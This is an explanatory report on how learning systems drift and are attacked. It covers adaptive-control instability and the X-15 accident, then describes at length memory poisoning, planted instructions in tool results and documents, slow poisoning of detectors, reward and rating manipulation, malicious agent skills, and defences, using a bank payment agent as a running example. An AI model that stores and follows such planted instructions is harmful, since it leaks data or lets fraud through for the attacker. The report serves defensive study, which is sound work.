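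Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues (1983), in *Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics*, showed how these rules could fail in practice. In simplified form, the rules change a gain k at the rate

dk/dt = w × e

Here e is the difference between the actual and desired output, and w is a measured signal, such as the output itself. A vibration that the controller can't remove appears in both. If each contains 0.1 sin(8t), their product is 0.01 sin²(8t), which is never negative and averages 0.005. The gain therefore rises by about 5 in 1,000 seconds, although the controller has nothing to learn. Halving the vibration's amplitude slows the drift to a quarter of its rate but doesn't stop it.

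A high gain becomes dangerous because real machines have fast dynamics that the designer's model leaves out, such as the bending of parts. In one of Rohrs and colleagues' simulations, the controller had to hold the output steady against a regular disturbance. The output appeared to settle into a constant small oscillation, but a gain kept drifting until the system became unstable, so anyone watching only the output would have had no warning. A bank that tracks only its agent's accuracy could similarly miss a gradual change in the agent's learned state.

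Drift is also more likely if the data vary too little. Suppose every genuine payment the agent sees is small and domestic. A scoring rule with weights of 2 for small and 0 for domestic gives these payments the same total, 2 points, as a rule with weights of 10 and −8. Random errors can move the weights a long way without affecting any decision. The first large domestic payment, however, would get 0 points under one rule and −8 under the other.

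### The X-15 accident

The X-15 was a rocket-powered research aircraft that the US Air Force and NASA flew between 1959 and 1968. One of the three aircraft had an adaptive controller. NASA's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* (1971) explains that this controller raised the gain until the controls began to oscillate slightly, then kept the gain near that level. The aircraft responded almost equally well in thin and dense air, and the designers didn't need precise knowledge of its aerodynamics. But the pilot's commands and stray signals could lower the gain at the wrong moment, and the gain sometimes went too high, which made the aircraft's motions grow.

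On 15 November 1967, this aircraft broke up, killing its pilot, Michael Adams. Barshi, Statler and Orr reconstruct the accident in *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident*. A minute after launch, an experiment's motor caused electrical arcing that disturbed the aircraft's systems. Adams reported warning lights, but ground control kept telling him that the flight looked good. He had also switched his main instrument to a rarely used mode, and later he apparently read it as if it were in its normal mode.

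The aircraft turned sideways and went into a spin. It came out of the spin into an inverted dive, and seven seconds later the adaptive controller began to drive the control surfaces back and forth as fast as they could move. The aircraft started to break up 17 seconds after that.

Barshi and colleagues conclude that the forces from this oscillation destroyed the aircraft, and that switching off the controller would probably have prevented the break-up. They also believe that Adams could very likely have recovered if ground control had aborted the mission at the first clear signs of trouble. So the controller was the immediate cause of the break-up but only one of several causes of the accident. Its failure also differed from the slow drift in Rohrs's analysis, because the controller was designed to keep the gain close to instability.

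Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky, in *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program*, emphasize the controller more. They simulated an 80% loss of control on one side of the aircraft and reproduced most of the accident, while a modern adaptive controller recovered from the same fault. But their model did not include a confused pilot or misleading instruments, and the simulated aircraft never came out of the spin. The result is therefore better evidence about the two controllers than about the accident as a whole.

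*A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident* (Dennehy, Orr and colleagues, 2014) calls it the only aerospace flight accident that killed crew on a vehicle with adaptive flight control. NASA still pursued adaptive control after the accident. According to NASA (2015), the controller for its Space Launch System rocket combines fixed gains with a simple adaptive part, which reacts more strongly to large errors and less strongly when it detects unwanted oscillation. Engineers tested it with an F/A-18 jet on more than 100 simulated rocket trajectories.

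### Remedies from control engineering

Researchers responded to the drift problem by modifying the update rules or by making sure that the inputs varied enough. Four of their remedies also make sense for the payment agent:

| Remedy | How it works | Use in the payment agent | Drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dead zone | Ignore errors below a threshold | Leave m alone if a payment is within €20 of it | Misses small but real changes |
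| Leakage | Keep pulling the setting towards a trusted value | Each month, move m a tenth of the way to the last figure that staff checked | Also weakens correct lessons |
| Projection | Keep the setting within fixed bounds | Keep m between €50 and €500 | Someone has to know the right bounds |
| Deliberate excitation | Vary the inputs enough to reveal the right setting | Call customers about some payments at random | Costs money or disturbs the system |

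In the vibration example, the gain drifts upwards by 0.005 per second. A dead zone of 0.1 would stop the drift, because the error never exceeds that size. Leakage of 1% per second towards zero would make the gain settle at 0.5, where the leakage cancels the drift. Projection with an upper bound of 2 would let the gain drift for 400 seconds and then hold it at 2, which is safe only if the machine is stable at that gain. *Trustable Autonomous Systems Using Adaptive Control*, by Matsutani, Annaswamy and colleagues, uses projection to make adaptive control robust to unmodelled dynamics, but only for linear systems whose full state the controller can measure.

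Deliberate excitation is the control engineer's version of exploration. Annaswamy and Fradkov trace the idea to Feldbaum, who argued in 1960 that a controller must probe the system to learn about it and also act cautiously to keep it stable. Probing and caution conflict most when the system is close to its limits. For the bank, random calls to customers are a good compromise because they provide information without risking money.

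### When others are learning too

The environment is harder to predict if it contains other learners. Suppose thieves use software that learns which kind of payment is easiest to steal. Let x be how much more lenient the bank is with transfers than with card payments, and y how much more the thieves favour transfers. The bank's extra loss is xy, which is positive when the bank is lenient where the thieves are active. The bank tries to reduce xy and the thieves try to increase it. The equilibrium is x = y = 0, where neither side gains by changing.

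Suppose both sides follow the slope of xy at the same time, with step size η:

x(next) = x − ηy
y(next) = y + ηx

When we square and add these two lines, the mixed terms cancel:

x² + y² becomes (1 + η²)(x² + y²)

The squared distance from the equilibrium is therefore multiplied by 1 + η² at every step. With η = 0.1, the factor is 1.01, and the distance itself grows by about 64% in 100 steps. The bank becomes stricter with transfers, the thieves move to cards, and the bank follows them. Each swing is larger than the last, even though both sides are improving their position against the opponent's latest move.

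Smaller steps only slow this down. With η = 0.01, the same growth takes about 10,000 steps, and *Near-optimal Local Convergence of Alternating Gradient Descent-Ascent for Minimax Optimization* (2021) proves that simultaneous steps diverge at any fixed step size. Taking turns, so that each side responds to the other's newest position, helps more. According to *A Variational Inequality Perspective on Generative Adversarial Networks* (2018), the distance then stays bounded, but the two sides keep circling without reaching the equilibrium. Their average positions do approach it. *On the O(1/T) Convergence of Alternating Gradient Descent-Ascent in Bilinear Games* (2025) shows that with small enough steps, the average also approaches equilibrium when the players choose probabilities for their actions, provided that some equilibrium uses every action. Its error shrinks in proportion to 1/T over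 T steps. Even with a good average, the bank can still be badly exposed every few weeks because its actual position keeps circling.

Circling is common beyond this example. In *Cycles in Adversarial Regularized Learning*, Mertikopoulos, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2017) studied a large family of standard learning methods in games where one player's gain is the other's loss. They found that almost every path returns arbitrarily close to its starting point infinitely often, even if the players use different methods from the family. *Online Learning in Periodic Zero-Sum Games* (2021) extends this kind of result to certain games whose payoffs change in a regular cycle.

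Learning can also become chaotic, meaning that tiny differences at the start lead to very different behaviour later. *Poincaré Recurrence, Cycles and Spurious Equilibria in Gradient-Descent-Ascent* (2019) cites a proof of chaos for a standard learning method in games with only two players and two actions each. A single shared function describes both players' incentives in these games, so chaos can arise even when the players aren't opponents.

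Even agents that share a goal can destabilise each other. Suppose the bank's staff can check 100 held payments a day, and an agent that sees 120 in the queue corrects 60% of the excess by holding 12 fewer the next day. With one such agent, the queue falls to 108 and then to about 103. But if four agents share the queue and each makes the same correction, the queue goes from 120 to 72, then to 139 and 45. When n agents each correct a share g of the gap between the queue and its target, the gap is multiplied by 1 − ng every day, so it shrinks only if g is below 2/n. Four agents would each have to correct less than half of the gap. Testing one agent alone would not reveal this problem.

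These results describe learners that follow simple mathematical rules, and language-model agents may behave differently. For example, they might detect the swings and agree to take turns. But they can also interfere with each other in ways the equations leave out, as happened with the shared table of contract terms that Lorica described.

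## How do attackers exploit an agent's ability to learn?

Attackers exploit learning by giving an agent experience that teaches it something false. They don't have to break into its memory or weights, because the agent makes the change itself. In tests from 2026, between zero and about three quarters of attacks changed an agent's later behaviour, depending on the model, the memory system and how closely the later task matched the topic of the planted experience.

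### What attackers can reach, know and want

| What the attacker can reach | Example at the bank | Who may suffer |
|---|---|---|
| Documents the agent reads | An invoice makes a false claim about a supplier | Everyone who pays that supplier |
| Conversations or transactions | A series of payments makes large amounts look normal | One customer, or everyone if agents share memory |
| Ratings and other feedback | Thieves confirm fraudulent payments as genuine | Everyone on the same model, if feedback changes the weights |
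| Shared tools or skills | A skill for reading invoices also steals passwords | Everyone whose agent installs it |

Attackers also differ in what they know. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) considers an outsider who has read the agent's public documentation but can't see its memory or find out which model it runs on. *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection* (Kloft and Laskov, 2010) assumes that the attacker knows the learning rule and everything the system has learned so far. The second assumption is safer for a designer because a thief with a stolen account, for example, can see its past payments and work out roughly what the agent considers normal.

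Most attackers want the agent to let something harmful through. Others may want to make it useless, for instance by causing so many false alarms that staff switch it off.

### Why one deception can last and spread

*MEMORYDOJO* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an email that falsely states that the user wants invoices forwarded to a certain address. An agent without memory might leak one invoice, but one that saves the claim as a preference might leak every later invoice, long after the email has left its context.

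A false claim, once stored, can also affect many later decisions. Suppose the payment agent has a 60% chance of storing a false claim about a supplier and, if it does, a 20% chance of finding and following that claim at each payment to the supplier. If the payments are independent, the chance of at least one bad decision in 20 payments is 0.6 × (1 − 0.8²⁰), or about 59%, which is almost the same as the 60% chance of storing the claim.

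If users share an agent's memory, one of them can harm the others. *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (Devarangadi Sunil, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) studied a hospital records agent whose memory served all the staff. An ordinary user could teach the agent to return the wrong patient's records to a colleague.

### Slow poisoning

An attacker can also teach an agent something false without telling it anything. Suppose a dishonest employee can submit some of a firm's payments and wants a large fraudulent one to go through later. The firm's honest payments average €100. The agent accepts any payment within r of its running mean, then moves the mean a tenth of the way towards that payment. The employee always submits payments that are r above the current mean, and nobody disputes them.

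Let d be how far the mean has already moved from €100. Each of the employee's payments pulls it up by r/10, and each honest payment pulls it back by d/10 on average. If the employee makes a share ν of the accepted payments, the two pulls balance when νr = (1 − ν)d, which gives:

d = νr/(1 − ν)

With €100 as the unit, r = 2 and ν = 5% give a shift of about 0.11, or €11. The employee could continue for years without moving the mean any further on average. But if ν is one half, the shift equals r, so the mean is €300 and an honest payment of €100 is at the edge of what the agent accepts. The protection then fails because honest payments below €100 are rejected and no longer pull the mean back.

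Kloft and Laskov proved this limit for detectors that flag anything too far from the mean of past data. Their simplest version assumes that the detector accepts all honest data. A second version drops this assumption but requires the detector to stop learning and return to a safe state if its false-alarm rate exceeds a set threshold. With a threshold of 0.5%, the maximum average shift in the example rises only from 0.105 to 0.116. However, an attacker who can cause false alarms can also stop the detector from learning.

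Kloft and Laskov also tested 20 kinds of attack on a web server, using real traffic. They calculated that an attacker would need to supply between 5.5% and 15.2% of the traffic, depending on the attack. In a simulation of the hardest attack, the attacker failed with 14% of the traffic and succeeded with 16%.

On a busy website, 5% of the traffic is a lot, but the payment agent keeps a separate figure for each customer. For a firm that makes 20 payments a month, 5% is a single payment. One figure for all customers would be much harder for an attacker to change, but it would fit most customers badly.

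The limit also depends on r staying fixed. The payment agent's actual rule is to hold anything above 3m, where m is the normal payment, so the attacker can get larger payments through as m rises. The same balance of pulls then gives m = 100(1 − ν)/(1 − 3ν), which grows without limit as ν approaches one third.

| Attacker's share of payments | Eventual limit with a fixed margin of €200 | Eventual limit at three times the normal payment |
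|---|---|---|
| 5% | €311 | €335 |
| 20% | €350 | €600 |
| 30% | €386 | €2,100 |
| 50% | €500, if honest payments still count | Keeps growing |

The difference is even larger if a thief makes all the payments. In 20 payments, the limit rises from €300 to €700 with the fixed margin and to about €11,500 with the actual rule. A designer could easily miss this, because the two rules treat an ordinary customer almost the same.

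A longer memory helps too. Suppose an attacker controls all new data and wants to move a mean based on 1,000 honest points by five times r. By Kloft and Laskov's formulas, this takes 5,000 points if the detector's memory has a fixed length, but at least 147,000 if it keeps everything. A detector that keeps everything would also be very slow to follow a real change.

### Steering an agent that learns from rewards

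A different attack makes good options look bad. It works in bandit problems, where a learner sees only the reward of the option it chose. The payment agent faces such a problem when it chooses whether to confirm a payment by phone, text message or app.

In *Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits*, Jun, Ma and colleagues (2018) studied an attacker who sees each choice and can lower the reward before the learner receives it. The attacker does this only when the learner chooses an option the attacker doesn't want. The learner soon rates those options as poor and rarely tries them again, so the attacker rarely has to interfere. The researchers proved that, for two standard algorithms, the total interference needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of rounds.

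One of these algorithms picks an option at random with probability 1/t in round t, so it makes about 10 random choices in 10,000 rounds and only 14 in a million. In a simulation with two options, the attack made the learner choose the worse one 9,994 times in 10,000 rounds, compared with 6 times without the attack. At the bank, a thief who can read a customer's text messages might fake a few failed phone calls and app requests. The agent would then confirm nearly everything by text.

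The attack takes more work if the agent never stops exploring. If the agent picks one of the three methods at random for 5% of payments, it will try phone or app about 333 times in 10,000 payments, and the thief has to spoil those attempts too. If the thief manages this, the agent will still prefer text messages, but staff will have many more chances to notice something odd.

Jun and colleagues also assume that the attacker can change a reward by any amount, which is impossible if the agent only records success or failure. *Near Optimal Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits and Defenses with Smoothed Responses* (2020) suggests that the other algorithm, UCB, may be especially easy to exploit because it makes no random choices.

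### Planting false memories

For a planted memory to work, the agent must store it, retrieve it later and act on it. In *Hidden in Memory*, Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026) measured each of these stages on six models. They supplied documents that led the assistants to store false claims about the user, then tested the effect in new sessions without the documents.

When the model decided what to store, GPT-5.5 saved 99.8% of the false claims about preferences and beliefs, and 91.5% of those meant to change how it carried out tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.6 saved 64.2% and 6.5%, respectively. Part of this difference comes from the surrounding software, since GPT-5.5 saved fewer false claims in set-ups modelled on Claude's and Gemini's.

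A separate model that selected relevant memories retrieved the false claim for 90% to 98% of requests close to the planted topic, but for only 3% to 18% of unrelated ones. Once a false claim was in context, agents followed it in 60% to 89% of closely related tasks. With all three stages combined, attacks succeeded on 3% to 66% of closely related tasks, depending on the model, and on at most 5% of unrelated tasks.

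That low rate would not reassure the bank much, because a false claim about a supplier only needs to surface when somebody pays that supplier, and the agent is likely to find it then.

Yang and colleagues compared five memory systems using an agent that ran on GPT-5.6-Luna. The agent worked through series of tasks in office work, travel, banking and messaging. In one early task, a tool returned a result containing a false instruction, which the researchers tracked through each memory system. They also tested a stronger version of the attack, tuned to each system, and ran trials in which the memory already held about 50 harmless conversations.

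| Memory system | Written | Retrieved in later tasks | Acted on in later tasks | Acted on, tuned attack | Acted on, long harmless history |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 99% | 90% | 21% | 44% | 5% |
| Graphiti | 98% | 33% | 8% | 9% | 2% |
| Letta | 99% | 65% | 15% | 46% | 0% |
| Mem0 | 61% | 57% | 8% | 21% | 3% |
| Memora | 98% | 86% | 20% | 30% | 5% |

Four of the five systems stored the instruction almost every time, so the differences between those four arose after storage. Graphiti, for example, stores the full text but retrieves short facts extracted from it, and these can leave out the instruction.

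The instruction also spread within the memory, because when an agent followed it, the record of that task could be saved as a new entry containing the same instruction. In about 40% of the A-MEM tasks where the agent retrieved the instruction, it retrieved a later copy or rewritten version, sometimes together with the original. Deleting the original entry would not have protected those tasks.

An agent's design matters as much as its memory system. Dash and colleagues attacked two open-source agents, OpenClaw and HERMES, both running on GPT-OSS-120B. OpenClaw stored the malicious content in 34% of cases and HERMES in 67%. Once stored, the content influenced a later session 17% of the time in OpenClaw and 65% in HERMES. Averaged over the types of attack, attacks passed every stage about 5% of the time in OpenClaw and 43% in HERMES. HERMES saves more and loads its memory at the start of every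 session, which helps it remember useful things but also makes it easier to poison. OpenClaw searches its memory only when it decides to.

### Do these attacks work in realistic conditions?

Several attacks become much weaker when the agent already has plenty of correct memories. When Devarangadi Sunil and colleagues attacked the hospital agent with its memory empty, 62% of attacks succeeded with GPT-4o-mini and 53% with Llama-3.1-8B. After they added six correct entries, two of them about the same patient, the rates fell to 6.67% and 0%. The correct entries crowded out the false ones in the search or gave the model a better example to follow. The experiment used two small, older models and a single pair of patients, so the exact figures may not apply to other agents.

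The long harmless history in Yang and colleagues' tests had a similar effect. Those runs also mixed different kinds of work, which weakens attacks too, but every system did better in mixed runs with the history than in mixed runs without it. A low rate per task can still add up. With Memora, the agent followed the false instruction in only 5% of later tasks, but it did so at least once in 45% of the runs.

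At the bank, new customers would probably be the easiest targets, since the agent has few correct notes about them. Some attacks also work outside the laboratory. Pulipaka and colleagues took 25 attacks that had worked in their tests and tried them by hand on the public websites of three assistants. ChatGPT and Claude each stored the false memory in 24 cases, and Kimi in 22.

### Poisoning through conversations and ratings

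Microsoft's chatbot Tay is an early example of users exploiting a system's openness to their input. Microsoft released Tay on Twitter in March 2016 and withdrew it within a day, after users got it to post racist and abusive messages. Microsoft blamed a coordinated attack. The case is weaker evidence about learning than its fame suggests, because some of the worst posts were Tay repeating users' words on request, and it is unclear how much Tay had learned.

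Attackers can also manipulate an agent less visibly, through the ratings it learns from. In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) studied an attacker who can only send messages and rate the answers, like any other user. They trained Zephyr-7B, a small open model, on 2,000 rated answers, a tenth of them from the attacker. Afterwards, the model chose a false claim about an invented animal in up to 65% of multiple-choice questions, compared with 5% before. It also wrote code with a particular security flaw in 60% of open-ended programming tasks. Its score on a general knowledge test barely changed, so a developer who relied on such a test before release would not have noticed the attack.

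Honest ratings gave little protection in a test with fake financial news. With 100 poisoned ratings among 10,000 honest ones, the model chose the false answer 73% of the time, compared with 34% without poisoning. In the slow-poisoning example, the limit on the attack depended on the attacker's share of the data, because every honest payment pulled the same mean back. But honest ratings of recipes or poems don't correct a false claim about the stock market. An attacker who picks a subject that few others rate may therefore need only a fixed number of ratings, however many users the model has.

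The attack was much weaker when the model had to state a false fact in its own words. Even with half of 10,000 ratings poisoned, only 16% of its answers contained the falsehood. A second training method also reduced the effect to 11% on multiple-choice questions. Hillel and colleagues used small models without the safeguards a company might add, so their results show a weakness in the training method, not how easily someone could poison a product such as Composer.

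### Malicious skills

The skills an agent installs are also part of its learned state, and strangers can supply them through public marketplaces. The largest known case is ClawHavoc, a campaign in early 2026 against ClawHub, the main marketplace for OpenClaw skills. According to *ASTELD* (2026), the security company Koi Security first found 341 malicious skills among 2,857, or about 12%, and later reports raised the total to 1,184. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) traces the malicious skills to twelve accounts, which also inflated the skills' download counts and ratings. ClawHub let anyone with an account more than a week old publish skills. The malicious skills stole passwords, access keys and cryptocurrency wallets.

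The 12% figure describes one marketplace during a campaign. *Do Not Mention This to the User* (2026) examined 98,380 skills from two registries and confirmed 157 as malicious, or 0.16%. It counted only skills whose harmful behaviour the researchers had verified, so the true share may be higher. *MalSkills* (2026) found 262 previously unreported malicious skills in three registries, even though all three already had security checks. According to *SKILLLITE* (2026), the EU's cybersecurity service CERT-EU reported in June 2026 that a fake "DeepSeek-Claw" skill had tricked developers and agents into running malicious installation steps.

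*MalSkillBench* (2026) analysed 703 malicious skills found in public ClawHub repositories and concluded that most came from a few large campaigns with the aims of ordinary software crime, such as stealing passwords. Some, however, rewrote the agent's own instructions to keep influencing it in later sessions. These attacks are closer to memory poisoning, and uninstalling the skill might not undo the change.

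### Filtering and labelling what enters memory

One defence is to scan documents before the agent reads them. Dash and colleagues tested four detectors built to find hidden instructions. The best, PromptArmor, caught 68% of the attacks and wrongly flagged 1% of harmless inputs. If the bank's agent read 10,000 documents a day and one was malicious, PromptArmor would raise about 100 false alarms and miss the malicious document about one time in three.

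The detectors did worst on attacks that contained no instruction, only a false statement that looked like an ordinary fact or a record of past work. PromptArmor caught 84% of the more obvious attacks but only 43% of these. Adapting it to memory poisoning didn't help, probably because the text alone doesn't show whether a plausible statement is true. For example, an invoice with a supplier's new bank details looks the same whether or not the supplier sent it.

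Another defence is to label outside text as untrusted and tell the model not to form memories from it. Pulipaka and colleagues found that this combination almost eliminated false memories in Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, but DeepSeek V4-Pro still stored 68% of the false claims about preferences and beliefs. They also used an automatic method to find better-worded instructions, which they tested without labels. These instructions cut Kimi-K2.6's rate from 95% to 6%, but the rate rose to 65% when the researchers let the attack adapt to the defence. Testing a defence only against old attacks may therefore make it look much stronger than it is.

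A promising alternative is to check the model's internal activity for signs of an attack. In open models, simple classifiers could usually detect from this activity whether a document contained a memory attack, even when trained on only 125 documents. They worked poorly when transferred directly to another model, so a developer would need to train one for each model.

Defenders can also filter the memory itself. Devarangadi Sunil and colleagues gave each entry a trust score that declined with age, but the threshold was hard to set. The agent rejected every entry when the threshold was too strict and let subtle attacks through when it was too loose.

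Dash and colleagues recommend recording each memory's source and checking the memory before the agent saves it. The payment agent could mark every note with its source and ignore any note that relaxes a check unless it is based on a staff verdict. That would stop a false invoice from changing how the agent treats a supplier, but not the dishonest employee, whose payments are real and undisputed, or a thief who answers the customer's phone and gives staff a false confirmation. To guard against these two, the bank needs limits that don't depend on what the agent has learned.

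## Does adapting to attackers make an agent safer?

Adapting makes an agent safer against attackers who change tactics without watching the agent closely, because a fixed defence becomes less effective as tactics change. It helps much less against an attacker who can predict how the agent will react, and such an attacker can even exploit the agent's learning.

### How quickly fixed defences go stale

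In *LAMDA*, Haque, Hossain and colleagues (2025) trained malware detectors on Android apps from 2013 and 2014 and tested them on later apps without retraining. One common type of detector missed 1.7% of malicious apps from the original period, 50.5% of those from 2016 and 2017, and 64.1% of those from 2018 to 2025. The false alarm rate stayed below 3% throughout, so a company that relied only on complaints about blocked apps would have missed the decline. The decline wasn't steady, since the detectors did better on apps from 2019 to 2022 than on those from 2018.

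Decay can also be much slower. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026) describes a Windows malware detector that was trained on the first three months of a 14-month dataset and then left unchanged. In the last two months it still caught 96.2% of malware, while a version retrained every month caught 99.5%. Malware from families absent from the fixed detector's training data grew from 1.3% to 18% of the monthly total over the 14 months, and in some months the fixed detector caught only about 70% of that malware.

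Fraud is harder to measure because the mix of payments varies so much. At the same target for catching fraud, one production model in *Dual-Stream LLM-Guided Reward Design for Reject-Inference-Aware Reinforcement Learning* (2026) scored 61% in April and 19% in May, a drop far too fast for ageing alone to explain. Comparing fixed and retrained models on the same payments is more informative, and *Does Explainability Survive Data Drift?* (2026) did this over four periods. The fixed model's F1 score, which combines the share of fraud caught with the share of alarms that are correct, fell from 0.27 to 0.20. Retrained models scored 6% to 10% higher than the fixed one but also declined.

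Phishing filters slowly become obsolete in the same way, as Fernando and Komninos (2026) explain in *Evaluating and Combatting the Impact of Concept Drift*. *DRIFT* (2026) studied detectors of the machine-generated web addresses that malware uses to contact its controllers. Even recently trained detectors degraded rapidly within one or two years, so retraining once a year may not be enough.

### The exposure window

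Suppose the payment agent needs 200 events to learn a new tactic and the attacker changes tactic every 500 events. Each new tactic then works for 200 events out of 500, so the agent is exposed 40% of the time, however well it finally learns. If L is the number of events needed to learn and P is the number between changes, the exposure is

E = L/P

as long as L is smaller than P. Otherwise, the agent never catches up.

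Attackers can also choose when to change tactics. If thieves switch as soon as a tactic stops working, they are always using one the agent hasn't learned. Learning can still protect the bank by making new tactics unprofitable. Suppose the agent takes 200 events to learn a tactic, and until then one event in 20 is a theft of €800. The thieves take €8,000. If each new tactic costs them €3,000 to develop, they make €5,000 in profit. If the agent learned in fewer than 75 events, they would lose money.

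The 200 events might consist of 120 that pass while the bank waits for customers to dispute payments, 50 that supply enough evidence, and 30 that pass while staff test and release the update. The bank could shorten each part:

| Change | Events needed to learn | Exposure | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 200 | 40% | None |
| Call customers, cutting the wait from 120 events to 10 | 90 | 18% | Staff time and disturbed customers |
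| Learn from 25 examples instead of 50 | 175 | 35% | More false alarms and easier poisoning |
| Cut testing and release from 30 events to 10 | 180 | 36% | More faulty updates |

In this example, getting outcomes sooner helps most, but people can check only a small share of cases. *DRMD* (2025) cites older estimates that developers submit up to 10,000 apps a day to Google's app store, while an average company can review about 80 a day by hand. Updating also takes time, and *When to Retrain* (2026) points out that the old model keeps making decisions until the new one is ready.

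More frequent retraining uses more computing power. In *Concept Drift Detection and Adaptive Retraining of Malware Classification Models*, Berruz Chungata, Jureček and colleagues (2026) used less computing power by retraining only when a test detected a change in the data. Their models were almost as accurate as models retrained on every batch of 50 samples. However, the task was to tell malware families apart, and the researchers tuned the models on the test data, so a detector in real use would probably be less accurate.

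### Catching an attack before learning from it

An agent can sometimes recognise a new attack without having learned about it. In *SR-Fraud*, Tan, Ma and Zhang (2026) replayed nine weeks of payments from a live system in which confirmed outcomes arrived two weeks late. In week eight, a single coordinated attack accounted for 206 of the 235 frauds. A conventional model that was retrained periodically caught 9.2 percentage points more of this attack than a fixed one, but its latest version predated the attack. A frozen agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 compared each payment with the user's recent history and caught 38.4 points more than the fixed model.

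The frozen agent took about 1.4 seconds per payment, compared with less than 0.1 for the conventional models. Its detection rate for the most valuable frauds was also 16.4 percentage points lower than the fixed model's. With rules learned from past mistakes, the agent's rate was 10.9 points higher than the fixed model's. A program admitted each rule only after testing it against confirmed outcomes.

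Learning from attacks improved the agent when each lesson had to pass that check, but made it much too strict otherwise. When the same language model instead wrote free-text lessons about its mistakes, it blocked 14.8% of all payments, although only 5% were fraudulent. With GPT-5.4, the figure was 41.4%. These agents caught more fraud, but mainly by blocking far more payments overall.

### When the opponent reacts to the agent

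Ordinary regret treats the events as fixed, even if an adaptive adversary chose them in response to the agent. In *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012) show how misleading this can be with a simple example in which the first action incurs no loss itself but determines every later loss.

At the bank, thieves might begin with a harmless test payment. If the agent approves it, they decide that the bank is an easy target and cause a loss of 1 in every later round, whatever the agent does. If the agent holds it, they leave for good. Let fₜ(x₁, …, xₜ) be the loss in round t, which can depend on every action so far. Ordinary regret changes only the current action and keeps the history:

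R = Σ fₜ(x₁, …, xₜ) − min_y Σ fₜ(x₁, …, xₜ₋₁, y)

Policy regret changes the history too:

P = Σ fₜ(x₁, …, xₜ) − min_y Σ fₜ(y, …, y)

Suppose the agent approves the test payment and there are 1,000 rounds. Its ordinary regret is 0, because no other action would have reduced the loss in any round. Its policy regret is 999, because an agent that always held payments would have lost nothing. An agent can also keep its ordinary regret low by provoking its opponent until every action is equally bad.

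Arora and colleagues prove that no learner can guarantee policy regret that grows more slowly than the number of rounds against every adaptive adversary. Holding the first payment doesn't solve this, because a different adversary might punish that instead. If the agent chooses between the two actions at random, at least one of these adversaries will cause an expected policy regret of at least 499.5 over 1,000 rounds.

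Better guarantees are possible if the opponent has a short memory, so that each loss depends only on the current action and the previous m actions. The learner can then repeat each action for a batch of rounds and learn only from the batch's average loss. The opponent's reaction to the previous choice affects only the first m rounds of a batch, so most of the feedback reflects the current choice. With this method, the standard algorithm EXP3 achieves policy regret of order T^(2/3) over T rounds, so the average regret per round falls towards zero as T grows.

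For three actions, a million rounds and an opponent who remembers one action, the formula gives batches of about 35 rounds and policy regret of at most about 0.06 per round. If the opponent remembers 30 actions, the best batch is about 540 rounds and the limit rises to about 0.17. Thieves who constantly test what works today fit the assumption of a short memory fairly well, but a gang that keeps a list of weak banks doesn't.

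### Exploiting a predictable learner

Opponents can also exploit a learner by leading it to favor the wrong action. Deng, Schneider and Sivan (2019) showed in *Strategizing against No-regret Learners* that, under mild conditions, an opponent can earn almost the Stackelberg value against any learner whose average regret against the best fixed action falls to zero. The Stackelberg value is the most the opponent could earn per round by announcing a fixed mix of tactics and letting the learner choose its best reply. In some games, the opponent can earn more than this if the learner is mean-based, meaning that it nearly always picks the action with the best total so far. Many standard algorithms are mean-based, including common versions of EXP3.

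Their example is a game in which the opponent chooses a row and the learner a column. In this version, with one small payoff set to 0.1, the first number in each cell is the learner's payoff and the second is the opponent's:

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 0.1, 0 | −1, −2 | 0, −2 |
| Bottom | −1, 0 | 1, −2 | 0, 2 |

The Stackelberg value is 0. But suppose the opponent plays Top for 500 rounds and then Bottom for 500. In the first half, the learner settles on Left. The totals after 500 rounds are 50 for Left, −500 for Middle and 0 for Right. Once the opponent switches to Bottom, Left's total falls to 0 within 50 rounds, so the learner moves to Right and the opponent earns 2 points per round. Middle would now be the learner's best choice, but its total from the first half is so low that the learner avoids it until the end.

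The opponent earns about 900 points and the learner earns about 0. The best fixed action would also have earned about 0, so the learner's regret is about 0. But the learner would have earned 450 points more if it had played Middle every time it played Right. Swap regret measures the gain from this kind of replacement. Deng and colleagues prove that an opponent can't earn significantly more than the Stackelberg value against a learner whose average swap regret falls to zero.

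The same limit holds if the learner has only two actions, or if the two sides' payoffs always add up to the same amount. The payment agent meets the first condition if it can only approve or hold payments, but not if it can also ask customers to confirm them in the app. It doesn't meet the second, because a needless hold costs the bank €5 and earns thieves nothing.

*The Complexity of Strategizing Against No-Regret Learners* (2026) proves that finding the best strategy against such learners is computationally hard. This gives the bank limited protection, because thieves need only a profitable strategy, and the one in this example is very simple.

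### Repeated attack and defence in Go

The board game Go is a clear test of whether repeated training can remove a weakness. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes an attacker that learned to beat KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program. The attacker loses to amateurs, but it beat KataGo by getting it to build a ring of stones and then capturing the ring. According to the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, the attacker won 97.3% of games when KataGo used 4,096 visits per move. Visits measure how much a program searches ahead, and KataGo is already superhuman at 64. One of the researchers learned to carry out the attack by hand.

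KataGo's developers then added ring positions to its training. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, found that the improved program never lost to the original attacker. But they then trained the attacker further against the new defence, using 8% as much computing as the defence, and it won 92% of games. They also tried nine rounds of alternating attack and defence, and a program built on a vision transformer, a different type of neural network.

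| Defended program | New attacker | Program's visits per move | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | Ring attack | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Ring attack | 65,536 | 27% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | "Gift" attack, in which KataGo gives away two stones | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
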